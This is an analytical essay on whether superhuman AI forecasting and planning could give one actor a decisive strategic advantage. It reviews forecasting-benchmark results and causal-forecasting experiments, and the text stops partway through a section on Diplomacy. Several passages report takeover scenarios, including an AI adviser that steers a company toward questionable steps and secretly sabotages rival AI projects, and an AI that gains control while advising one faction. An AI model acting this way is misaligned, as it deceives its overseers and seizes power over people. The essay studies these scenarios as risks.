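# Superhuman Forecasting and Strategy as a Route to Decisive Strategic Advantage

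## What the claim says and what it would take

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over all rivals large enough to allow complete world domination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might follow from building machines that far outperform humans at nearly every kind of thinking. In most accounts, whoever is ahead in AI gains this advantage through technology, by getting better weapons or a faster-growing economy until rivals can no longer resist. In another account, the advantage comes from foresight. An AI system that predicts events and plans much better than anyone else could let its user, or the system itself, outmanoeuvre every rival until none could stop it.

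Serious work on business and government already contains related ideas. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) notes that many theories of business strategy trace unusual profits to a superior ability to predict what resources will be worth. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, counts forecasting and planning among the basic functions of statecraft. It lists as an open question what would enable AI to exceed humans at devising strategy and negotiating tactics, and it connects that question to "the possibility of decisive advantage". But a firm that gets rich by predicting the price of copper does not gain control over its competitors. The claim about AI has to explain how an ordinary advantage of that kind would lead to domination.

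### What makes an advantage decisive

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as "technological and other advantages" sufficient for world domination, a definition quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). The words "and other" mean that the advantage could consist of better judgement. An actor that could dominate the world but chose not to would still have the advantage, because the definition concerns only what the holder could do.

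If the holder did use its decisive strategic advantage, the result would be a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. According to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), such an agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that stayed out of sight and enforced a few background rules. A decisive lead can produce a singleton because an agency that had one could stop others from catching up. A singleton could also form without a winner, if all advanced societies came to share the same values.

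How big the lead must be depends on what the rivals can do. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, because the holder may also need to be safe from every existing or future attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related point by numbering successive generations of AI. Perhaps no level dominates the one just before it, and a system at level 30 gives its owner mastery over rivals at level 15 but not over rivals only slightly behind. Advocates of racing seem to assume that some level does dominate every level below it.

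The advantage from foresight also depends on the predictive edge, the amount by which one actor's probabilities are more accurate than those its rivals act on. A state with a superb forecasting system has no edge over a neighbour that rents the same system.

Later writers have altered the definition. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adopts a definition made for states: the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. Unlike Bostrom's wording, this specifies how long the advantage must last.

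*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first essay in a series on concrete routes to such an advantage, argues that Bostrom's definition is too broad to test a route against and proposes a narrower one. An actor has a decisive advantage if it has both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own. The definition uses this ability as its test because, on this view, an actor in that position will eventually dominate. It also requires will because an option that an actor would never take, even in retaliation, gives it no leverage over others. A bioweapon that killed all but a few immune people might therefore be decisive for a terrorist group but worthless to a democracy.

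The essay's test is only partly narrower than Bostrom's. It is stricter about motive but looser about outcome, because the holder only has to freeze its rivals' technology, not rule them. A treaty that placed advanced AI in one international project and strongly punished defectors would meet the test, with the countries leading the project as the holders.

The early Cold War shows how the definitions can give different answers. According to the essay, for some years only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war, but President Eisenhower was horrified by how many people it would kill. Under the essay's definition, the country had no decisive advantage because it lacked the will to attack, regardless of what its bombers could have done. Under Bostrom's, the answer depends on whether the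 bombs would have been enough. Readers debated that in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book. One thought an unrestrained America could have dominated the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

### Forecasting, strategizing and acting

An actor can be good at forecasting without being good at strategy or able to act, but discussions of "superhuman strategy" tend to treat these abilities as one. Forecasting means assigning probabilities to events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. Strategizing means choosing actions based on those probabilities, including the probabilities of other people's responses. Acting requires resources such as money, staff, weapons, legal authority and access. A general staff may correctly expect an attack in spring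 and see that withdrawing behind the river would blunt it, but lack the fuel to withdraw.

Forecasting is the easiest of these to measure, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran tournaments in which volunteers assigned probabilities to political and economic questions, and a small share of them did much better than the rest. A superforecaster is someone who ranks among the most accurate in such tournaments. According to *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*, written by Tetlock's co-author, their book *Superforecasting* (2015) set off a boom in competitive forecasting. AI systems now enter the same contests as people.

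The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

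On this scale, if the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the second term depends on the forecaster's error. If the true chance is 80%, an actor who states 80% has an expected score of 0.16, and a rival who states 60% has an expected score of 0.20. The gap of 0.04 is the predictive edge on that question. It does not measure what the edge is worth, which depends on what the two actors can do with their forecasts.

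Strategizing has no scoring rule of this kind. In chess the objective is fixed and anyone can check who won, but a strategic decision, as *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* observes, rests on assessments that nobody can validate until long after the choice. Pruet and colleagues offer one candidate measure, the effective planning horizon, which is the number of successive decisions over which a system can still reliably evaluate consequences. Their example is the trap, a move that looks attractive at first and turns out badly only later. A planner who sees nine moves ahead can set a trap that takes effect on the seventh, and an opponent who sees five will fall for it. The top of the scale is what Bostrom named the strategizing superpower, a far superhuman ability to plan towards distant goals and overcome intelligent opposition.

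*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post on an AI-risk forum, proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, those that surpass the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The abilities this requires include predicting people and groups, persuading them and building coalitions, and planning and gathering resources over years. A commenter objected that a small agent on a laptop, with little money, would achieve little. The reply was that such an agent does not meet the definition, which covers resources as well as reasoning. Excellent reasoning alone is therefore not enough to show that an AI system is strategically superhuman.

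States face a similar problem. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it.

### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the route from foresight to domination needs at least these steps:

Premise 1: An AI system forecasts better than its user's rivals can.

Premise 2: That accuracy extends to the consequences of actions, and so leads to better plans.

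Premise 3: Better plans yield growing gains against opponents who respond.

Premise 4: The lead becomes too large, and lasts too long, for any coalition of rivals to reverse.

Conclusion: Whoever controls the system's plans has a decisive strategic advantage.

The first premise is a comparison with rivals who also have AI systems. The second requires more than a good record in forecasting tournaments, which test predictions of what will happen, generally in cases where the competitors cannot change the outcome. A planner needs to know what would happen under each of several courses of action, most of which nobody will try.

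The third premise involves opponents who respond. They may copy a successful plan, hide their intentions, bluff, or have strategists of the same kind. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, imagines states whose AI models play mostly against other states' models, trading dozens of moves a day. The word "growing" also matters, because an actor that starts small and makes only small gains will stay small for a long time. Suppose an actor starts with 1% of the world's resources and increases its holdings by 10% a year while everyone else's grow by 3%. It needs about 70 years to reach half of the total. With 50% growth a year, it needs about 12. The argument therefore requires either that planning has a very large effect on growth or that nobody copies the method or combines against the leader for a long time.

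The fourth premise is what makes a large lead decisive. Being ahead of each rival separately is not enough if several of them could undo the lead together.

The conclusion depends on every premise, so their probabilities multiply. A reader who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the conclusion about a 24% chance. That figure would apply only to this route, and an actor might still win by other means. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists eight candidate pathways, including disarming nuclear strikes, drone swarms, nanotechnology and "unknown unknowns", but does not list superior planning separately. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do include much better strategic decision-making, along with new kinds of weapons, among the things that might undermine an adversary's nuclear deterrent.

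*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) describes a scenario in which the whole chain holds. Google starts to use an AI adviser to guide its product launches and strategy, and grows more powerful as a result. The adviser nudges the company towards increasingly questionable steps, which society is by then too weak to stop. Good advice builds Google's lead, and code that the adviser wrote then makes the lead permanent by quietly sabotaging other AI projects, which leaves Google as the dominant world power.

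### Who would hold the advantage

"Decisive" means something different for each possible holder, because each has different rivals to beat.

An AI system acting for itself has the most opponents, including its developers, who can at the outset switch it off. Bostrom accordingly reserves "superpower" for an ability that substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization (*Superintelligence 8*, another instalment of the reading group). The system might not have to face all its opponents at once. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on *Superintelligence 7*, suggested that a takeover could look like a world war between human factions, in which an AI serves as "strategic advisor" to one of them and somehow ends up in charge. Sotala describes a quieter version, in which an AI officially only advises a corporation, but its advice has never been wrong and no employee will risk their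 job by going against it.

Such a system could also do great harm well short of domination. Sotala uses "major strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough to threaten a global catastrophe, one that kills ten million people or more.

A small group inside a laboratory or a government would first face opponents at home, namely colleagues, courts, regulators and the army. 80,000 Hours argues in *Extreme power concentration* that people who control AI systems could seize power through some of the same dynamics that might let a misaligned AI do so. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on advanced AI. It would be decisive within one country, but it would be decisive in Bostrom's sense only if that country could then dominate the others. A coup and international dominance can occur together, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an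 AI Race* (2026) warns that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States.

The group's other difficulty is its size. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calculated that a project with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive would still account for only a modest fraction of world output. He thought a sudden change in which resources matter was a more realistic path.

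A state starts with an army and a treasury, but its rivals may have nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest stress that the state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level. Better foresight helps with that only if it applies to the retaliation itself, for instance by revealing what an enemy's leaders would do under attack. Pruet and colleagues consider an extreme case in which AI reconstructs roughly what a foreign cabinet said in private, without a spy or a leak. Rivals who saw such a capability coming might try to sabotage it first. They might also expect to catch up, and a five-year lead, however overwhelming, does not meet the requirement that the advantage last indefinitely.

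A state or group has to meet one more condition than an AI system acting for itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that humans must remain in control of the leading AI systems throughout. If humans lose control, the advantage goes to the AI or to nobody.

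## How accurate AI forecasters are compared with the best humans

The first premise of the argument is that an AI system forecasts better than its user's rivals can. Most of the evidence comes from two ongoing public contests, ForecastBench and FutureEval, which compare AI systems with very accurate human forecasters. By late 2026, the best systems were about as accurate as those humans on questions that resolve within weeks or months, and neither contest had shown a clear AI lead.

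### How a forecasting system works

A language model can answer a forecasting question directly, but its training data stops at a certain date, so developers build a program around the model, called a scaffold, that takes it through a series of research steps. The company Cassi AI built the system that led ForecastBench in July 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes how it works. The system generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent material, and filters out what is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

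For the July 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the author asked a system made by the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes it answered 7% and cited 212 sources. Its main reason was that several unlikely things would all have to happen, including the development of a defence against more than 200 viruses and its widespread use by the public. A competing system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring, but the outcome won't be known until 2040.

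Some steps improve accuracy more than others. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that removing web search made one system's Brier score 3.6 times worse in a live test. Combining forecasts helps because different models make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Many systems also correct the final probability, q, using Platt scaling. This method converts q into log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), multiplies the result by one constant and adds another. The developer chooses both constants to fit past results. If the multiplier is 1.5 and the added constant is zero, a forecast of 80% becomes 89%. On yes-or-no questions, this correction improved the Brier scores of Metaculus's bots by 0.016.

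A good scaffold improves a bot's forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, according to the same synthesis. In an autumn 2025 tournament, the five best scaffolded bots beat a simple bot using the same model by 5 to 11 points per question, while new models were adding about 0.9 points a month.

Developers usually tune AI forecasters on questions that have already resolved, because waiting for new ones to resolve is slow. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* says that most of the work behind its rankings happened this way. Accuracy measured on old questions is unreliable because a search can turn up an article written after the event. Several early papers that claimed parity with the best humans relied on such tests. One reported a Brier score of 0.0934 for its system against 0.0952 for a human crowd on 177 past questions,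 but an informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result. ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid the problem by asking only about events that have not happened yet.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an automated contest with a new round every two weeks. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes its design as of October 2025. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of political violence. An example is whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its average for the previous year. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, such as whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would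 cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, before the current AI systems existed, so the two groups have never forecast the same events. To compare them, the benchmark adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. On a market question, for instance, it subtracts the squared error of the market price, so a forecaster loses little by doing badly where the market also did badly.

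In October 2025 superforecasters still led, with an adjusted score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (lower is better). The superforecasters' error was 68% lower than that of always answering 50%, and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and expected the best models to match superforecasters in November 2026.

AI systems reached statistical parity with superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that Cassi's system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with a p-value of 0.41. This means that if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with p-values between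 0.14 and 0.16. On market questions, Cassi ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before. On dataset questions, AI had matched superforecasters in May, and 17 submissions ranked above them by July in a preliminary ranking based only on those questions.

A high p-value means that the data don't show a difference between two forecasters, not that the two are equally accurate. The count of 17 also calls for some caution, because submissions can appear on the preliminary ranking about ten days after entry, and early positions have changed before. Four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on that ranking in March 2026, but three had fallen below them by mid-April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Many systems enter every two weeks, so some will also rank above the superforecasters by luck. The Institute's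 stability analysis suggests that the early results are robust, but it too concludes that the evidence fits parity better than an AI lead.

### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by Metaculus, compares humans and AI systems on the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals, chosen from the platform's top forecasters, answered 99 of those questions, and the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not affect which bots were chosen. It then combined each group's forecasts, generally by taking the median, and compared the two.

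The scores are logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability it gave to the actual outcome and the probability the professionals gave. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and zero means that the two were equal. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for every season in which the professionals took part:

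| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically clear win for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots made no visible progress against the professionals for about a year, then closed almost the whole gap. The summer difference has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of roughly six points in either direction. This rules out a human lead like the one in 2025, but either side could still have a modest lead. The change from spring to summer is too small to count as a trend.

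Individual professionals still do better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. In summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. Bots evidently gain more from teaming up than professionals do, perhaps because each bot occasionally makes errors the others don't. But adding more bots does not always help, and a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

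Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* put the overall gap between the bots and the professionals at 1.25 points. The professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and ahead on numerical ones. These differences between question types could easily be noise, because the comparisons included only nine multiple-choice questions and 21 numerical ones.

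Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions that is open to both humans and bots. In spring 2026, humans came first and second, and Preseen's system came third. In July, forecasters on the platform put the chance that a bot would win the summer Cup at 15%. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August, with that tournament still under way, a bot was in first place and bots held five of the top ten positions. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans, but he now thinks they are close.

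Luck plays a large part in a contest of this length. When Astral Codex Ten compared the spring results with the summer standings in July, only two humans and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. One bot that did well in spring had dropped to about 40th. De Neufville himself compares the Cup to an exhibition match. Metaculus will close the autumn Cup on 1 January 2027.

### Good Judgment's objections

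Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the claim of parity. Its reply to the July results, *Not So Fast*, came out within days, and most of the objections concern the human side of ForecastBench.

One objection is that the human scores are out of date. They come from a single exercise in 2024, and the Institute warns that its extrapolation from them becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December. FutureEval largely answers this objection, because its professionals forecast in 2026 on the same questions as the bots. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus in its own support, noting that the professionals had won every quarterly contest "by a large margin". That described the results up to mid-2025, but the spring and summer 2026 results, which came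 out later, do not show the professionals winning by a large margin.

Human forecasters have also been improving because they now use AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, made people 24–28% more accurate. It also reports that Metaculus's professionals use language models. So the bots in FutureEval came close to matching skilled people who had some access to the same technology.

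Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, with little chance to revise. About eight of them answered each question, whereas the company normally assigns at least 16, who discuss the question, challenge one another and update their forecasts as news arrives. It cites randomized trials from the research project behind superforecasting, in which teams consistently beat individuals. FutureEval does not settle this point, because its human "team" is a statistical combination of forecasts from ten people who don't reach a view together. The objection matters for any claim about defeating rivals, because a government facing a serious threat would use something more like Good Judgment's method.

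The choice of questions is harder to defend. Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations in which data are scarce. Many ForecastBench questions, including many from markets, can be answered largely from past records. One example is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July ever measured. FutureEval's questions are somewhat closer to the clients' concerns, because people write them and they cover elections, geopolitics and nuclear risk, but they all resolve within a few months. ForecastBench has questions that run for up to ten years, but most of those are still open.

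This leaves little evidence about the forecasts long-range strategy would need. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. The author, who supports such a treaty, did not accept the figures and thought the systems were probably not good at this kind of question. The systems' records on elections and car sales cannot show whether he was right.

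Good Judgment's remaining objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench includes a recent price with each market question, and Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. It matched the price exactly in 26 of 122 cases. Because markets are usually accurate, the copying earned GPT-4.5 a good score, but that score is almost no evidence of its own forecasting ability.

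### Information beyond the market price

Whether a system copies market prices matters even more for strategic advantage than for a leaderboard. If one actor's system reproduces a public price and a rival looks it up, both act on the same probabilities and neither has a predictive edge, however good their Brier scores are. An actor gains an edge only from information that the price does not already contain.

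A forecaster can supply such information even if it is less accurate than the market. Suppose that neither is biased, that the market typically misses the true chance of an event by 0.10, and that an AI system misses it by 0.12. A suitably weighted average of the two is more accurate than the market price alone if the correlation between their errors is below 0.10/0.12, or about 0.83. At a correlation of 0.5, the best average gives the AI system about a third of the weight and reduces the mean squared error from 0.0100 to about 0.0087. A system that only copies the market price makes the same errors as the market, so the correlation is 1 and averaging adds nothing.

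*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report, provided the first careful evidence that an AI system could pass this test. The system it describes searches repeatedly and then corrects its probabilities statistically. On a set of questions from heavily traded prediction markets, the system was less accurate than the market, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone.

A much larger analysis of ForecastBench is less favourable to most systems. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) examined 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the day forecasts were due. That is a demanding standard, because the price given in the prompt was ten days older. But three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have done by copying even that older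 price.

No entry clearly beat the market after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, a few of which would look impressive by chance. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, copying the market price given in the prompt would score 70.9. The superforecasters' median scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6. Without the correction, Cassi's result against the market has a p-value of 0.004. Considering that result alone is partly justified because the Institute had singled out Cassi before Dominus ran the tests.

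These figures weaken Good Judgment's suspicion in Cassi's case, since a system that only copied market prices would not score so far above the line. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and some of their written explanations refer to them. But the suspicion is well supported for ordinary language models. ForecastBench tests some models both with and without the market price, giving them no tools or extra research in either case. They scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored higher still.

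Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, reached a similar conclusion from 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Language models added close to zero information to market prices, and the amount did not increase with model scale. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, but the human figure comes from a single round, in which Dominus counts only 57 resolved market questions.

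Good Judgment summarizes a narrower test, in which the *Financial Times* compared forecasts of US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions since November 2024 from an AI system, the market and Good Judgment's superforecasters. The AI system matched the market, and the superforecasters did better than both. The AI system's explanations referred to market trackers as a starting point. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market's probability was in the low nineties and the AI system's fell below 90%. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* describes an earlier *Financial Times* article that found superforecasters were on average 30% more accurate than futures markets on such decisions in 2024 and 2025.

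The comparison supports the view that human judgement can still add something to a price. But the Federal Reserve normally makes only eight scheduled rate decisions a year, so the AI test covered little more than a dozen. Some of the differences in score were also tiny. When the Fed cut rates in September 2025, a forecast of 100% received a Brier score of 0, and a forecast of 92% would have received 0.0064. The test involved only one AI system, on a subject where many professional traders already compete to set the price.

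### From parity to superiority

Premise 1 requires a lead over rivals who can read the same market prices, employ their own experts and run AI systems too, so parity with the best humans is not enough. The premise depends on how far one such actor could get ahead of another.

FutureEval's bots also compete with one another, so their scores give a rough measure of how much the entrants differ in accuracy. In spring 2026 the winner averaged 18.9 points per question against the field, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.2 to 22.6. The second-placed bot averaged 18.3 and the tenth 13.9, and the intervals of all three overlap. The five-point gap between first and tenth means that the winner gave actual outcomes roughly 5% more probability. Several developers working separately reached much the same accuracy, and some of the leading bots in earlier seasons took less than 40 hours to build.

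Accuracy may also have a ceiling not far above the human level. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that much of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves. This is the p(1 − p) term in the expected Brier score, which no forecaster can reduce. Superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 on ForecastBench. If half of that is irreducible, no system could beat them by more than about 0.04 on such questions, twice their lead over GPT-4.5.

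Nobody knows what the irreducible share is. Astral Codex Ten, which quotes Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction but generally disagrees with them, calls forecasting a good test of whether AI stalls near the best human performance. If bots keep improving at their recent rate, they should be well ahead of the top humans by mid-2027, but if they level off, that would support Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction. The two FutureEval results from 2026 are consistent with either outcome.

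Public contests cannot rule out a far better system that its owner keeps secret. An intelligence agency or a leading laboratory with such a system would have good reason not to enter it. But that system would have to outperform several strong AI competitors as well as the best humans, on questions whose answers can't be inferred from a public price. No published result shows an AI system doing that.

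## From predicting events to choosing plans

Suppose an actor did have a forecasting system well ahead of its rivals'. Premise 2 requires that the system also accurately predict the consequences of actions, which public forecasting contests barely test. The evidence comes from a few experiments on conditional and causal questions, and from games.

### How a planner uses forecasts

A planner lists the actions open to it and estimates the probability of each outcome that matters under each action, written P(outcome | do(action)). The "do" marks a causal forecast, which predicts what the action would bring about rather than what tends to occur alongside it. For each action, the planner multiplies each outcome's probability by its value and adds up the results, then chooses the action with the highest total. After acting, it observes what happened, revises its probabilities and plans again.

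A government fears a bread shortage and could release grain from its reserves. A shortage would cost 100 units and a release costs 15. If a release would cut the chance of a shortage from 30% to 10%, the expected cost of releasing is 15 + 10 = 25, against 30 for waiting. If it would cut the chance only to 20%, the expected cost of releasing is 35 and the government should wait. The decision depends on the difference between two causal forecasts, the chance of a shortage with a release and the chance without one. A forecaster with an excellent record of predicting shortages might still not know how large that difference is.

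The list of actions matters too. A government that never thinks of buying grain abroad will not do so, however good its probabilities are.

### When a conditional forecast misleads

A conditional forecast, P(Y | X), is the probability of Y given that X occurs. It can differ greatly from P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone acts to bring about X. For example, governments tend to release grain after bad harvests, so shortages may be more common in years with a release, even if every release helped.

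FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives an example from AI policy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 estimated about a 62% chance that AI would cause more than a billion dollars of damage if the United States passed a legislative pause on training frontier models, and an 8% chance if it did not. The model gave a pause only a 1.5% chance of passing, reasoning that Congress opposed it and would change course only after a major shock. Such a shock would drive both the pause and the damage, so the gap between the two estimates does not show a legislator that a pause causes disasters.

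Some invented figures reproduce all three forecasts. In this example, a shock has a 3% chance of happening. Congress passes a pause in 45% of cases after a shock and in 0.2% of cases without one. The chance of a disaster is 70% with a shock and 7% without one, whether or not there is a pause. A pause then has a 1.5% chance of passing, and the chance of disaster is 62% given a pause and 8% otherwise. Yet someone who could decide by decree whether to pause would face a 9% risk of disaster either way.

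The two kinds of forecast differ only in how they weight the possible circumstances, z:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z | X)

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z)

The second formula holds if z covers every common cause of X and Y. In the example, the conditional forecast puts 87% of its weight on worlds with a shock, because most pauses happen in those worlds, while the causal forecast puts only 3% of its weight on them. Treating the conditional forecast as causal can even reverse the apparent sign of an effect. If a pause halved the risk in every circumstance, the conditional forecasts would still be 31% with a pause and 8% without, so a planner who relied on them would wrongly reject the pause.

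In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, Alexander (2026) describes a way to apply the formula. A forecaster makes a separate forecast for each combination of background conditions, then compares cases that differ only in the action. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI system. At least one company is trying something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method also depends on someone identifying the right conditions.

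FutureSearch takes a simpler approach, telling its system to imagine being in the room with the decision-maker and to forecast the outcome of each option, including how other people will react. The company thinks this works when one person is deciding, has supplied the context, will decide soon and cannot easily reverse the decision. Those conditions suit a grant-maker but fit grand strategy poorly, since cabinets decide by committee and often change their minds. FutureSearch offers no accuracy scores for the method. It judges the method by reading the system's reasoning, which it thinks is as good as a great human adviser's.

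### Experiments with conditional and causal questions

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found in tests around late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed partly to misunderstand what a conditional was. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. They would not guess whether it was better than an average smart person. The Institute is preparing a benchmark that should give a clearer answer within a few months.

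Causal questions are harder to score, because no one can observe what would have happened if one thing had been different. The Institute's researchers get round this in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) by using Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization* in which rival civilizations found cities, develop technologies and fight. They give each forecaster a report on a game at turn 60, with roughly 300 lines of text and six maps, and ask about later turns. To pose a causal question, they copy the saved game, change one thing and let the computer play on. In one trial they switched a civilization's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury.

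Even without any change, the game was hard to predict. Nine models' average Brier scores on yes-or-no questions ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, where lower is better and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Their combined average worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210. The models also seem to have underestimated the chance of bad outcomes. A civilization's treasury should fall below a model's stated tenth percentile 10% of the time, but in one analysis it did so about half the time at the longest horizons. A planner with this fault would accept some dangerous plans because it underestimated their risk.

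When the researchers changed a game and told the models about it, all nine moved their forecasts closer to the truth on average, so they had some sense of what the changes would do, though their understanding may still have been weak. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 on unchanged games but 0.360 on games with the switch to a republic (lower is better), much worse than if it had answered 50% throughout. It scored 0.165 when the question included a dummy condition that changed nothing, which suggests that the conditional wording did not cause the worse score.

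Lee and colleagues call this part of their work a demonstration. They score each forecast against a single continuation of the game, so luck affects the results, and the computer-controlled civilizations follow fixed rules and do not adapt as people would. The work also has no useful human baseline yet, because the ten volunteers who tried 24 of the questions did only about as well as they would have by giving every possible answer equal probability.

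### Forecasts of AI progress

Anyone planning around AI also has to forecast AI progress. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its speed every year. His example is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, before the year ended.

Some experts say forecasting errors need no special explanation, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty and people notice the surprising ones. But errors that are repeatedly in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. Even AI forecasting improved sooner than Bastani and colleagues' trend line implied.

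Such errors could ruin a strategy that otherwise looked sound. A laboratory might expect rivals to need three years to match its system, and plan to spend the third year making its lead permanent. If the rivals need only one year, the lead will be gone before that work begins. On the other hand, an actor that forecast AI progress correctly while all its rivals kept underestimating it would have a large predictive edge on the question that mattered most to all of them.

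### Diplomacy and simulated crises

Strategy games test the whole planning process, because a player has to choose actions and then deal with the opponents' replies. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power. They negotiate, often in private and without binding promises, and then submit their orders simultaneously.

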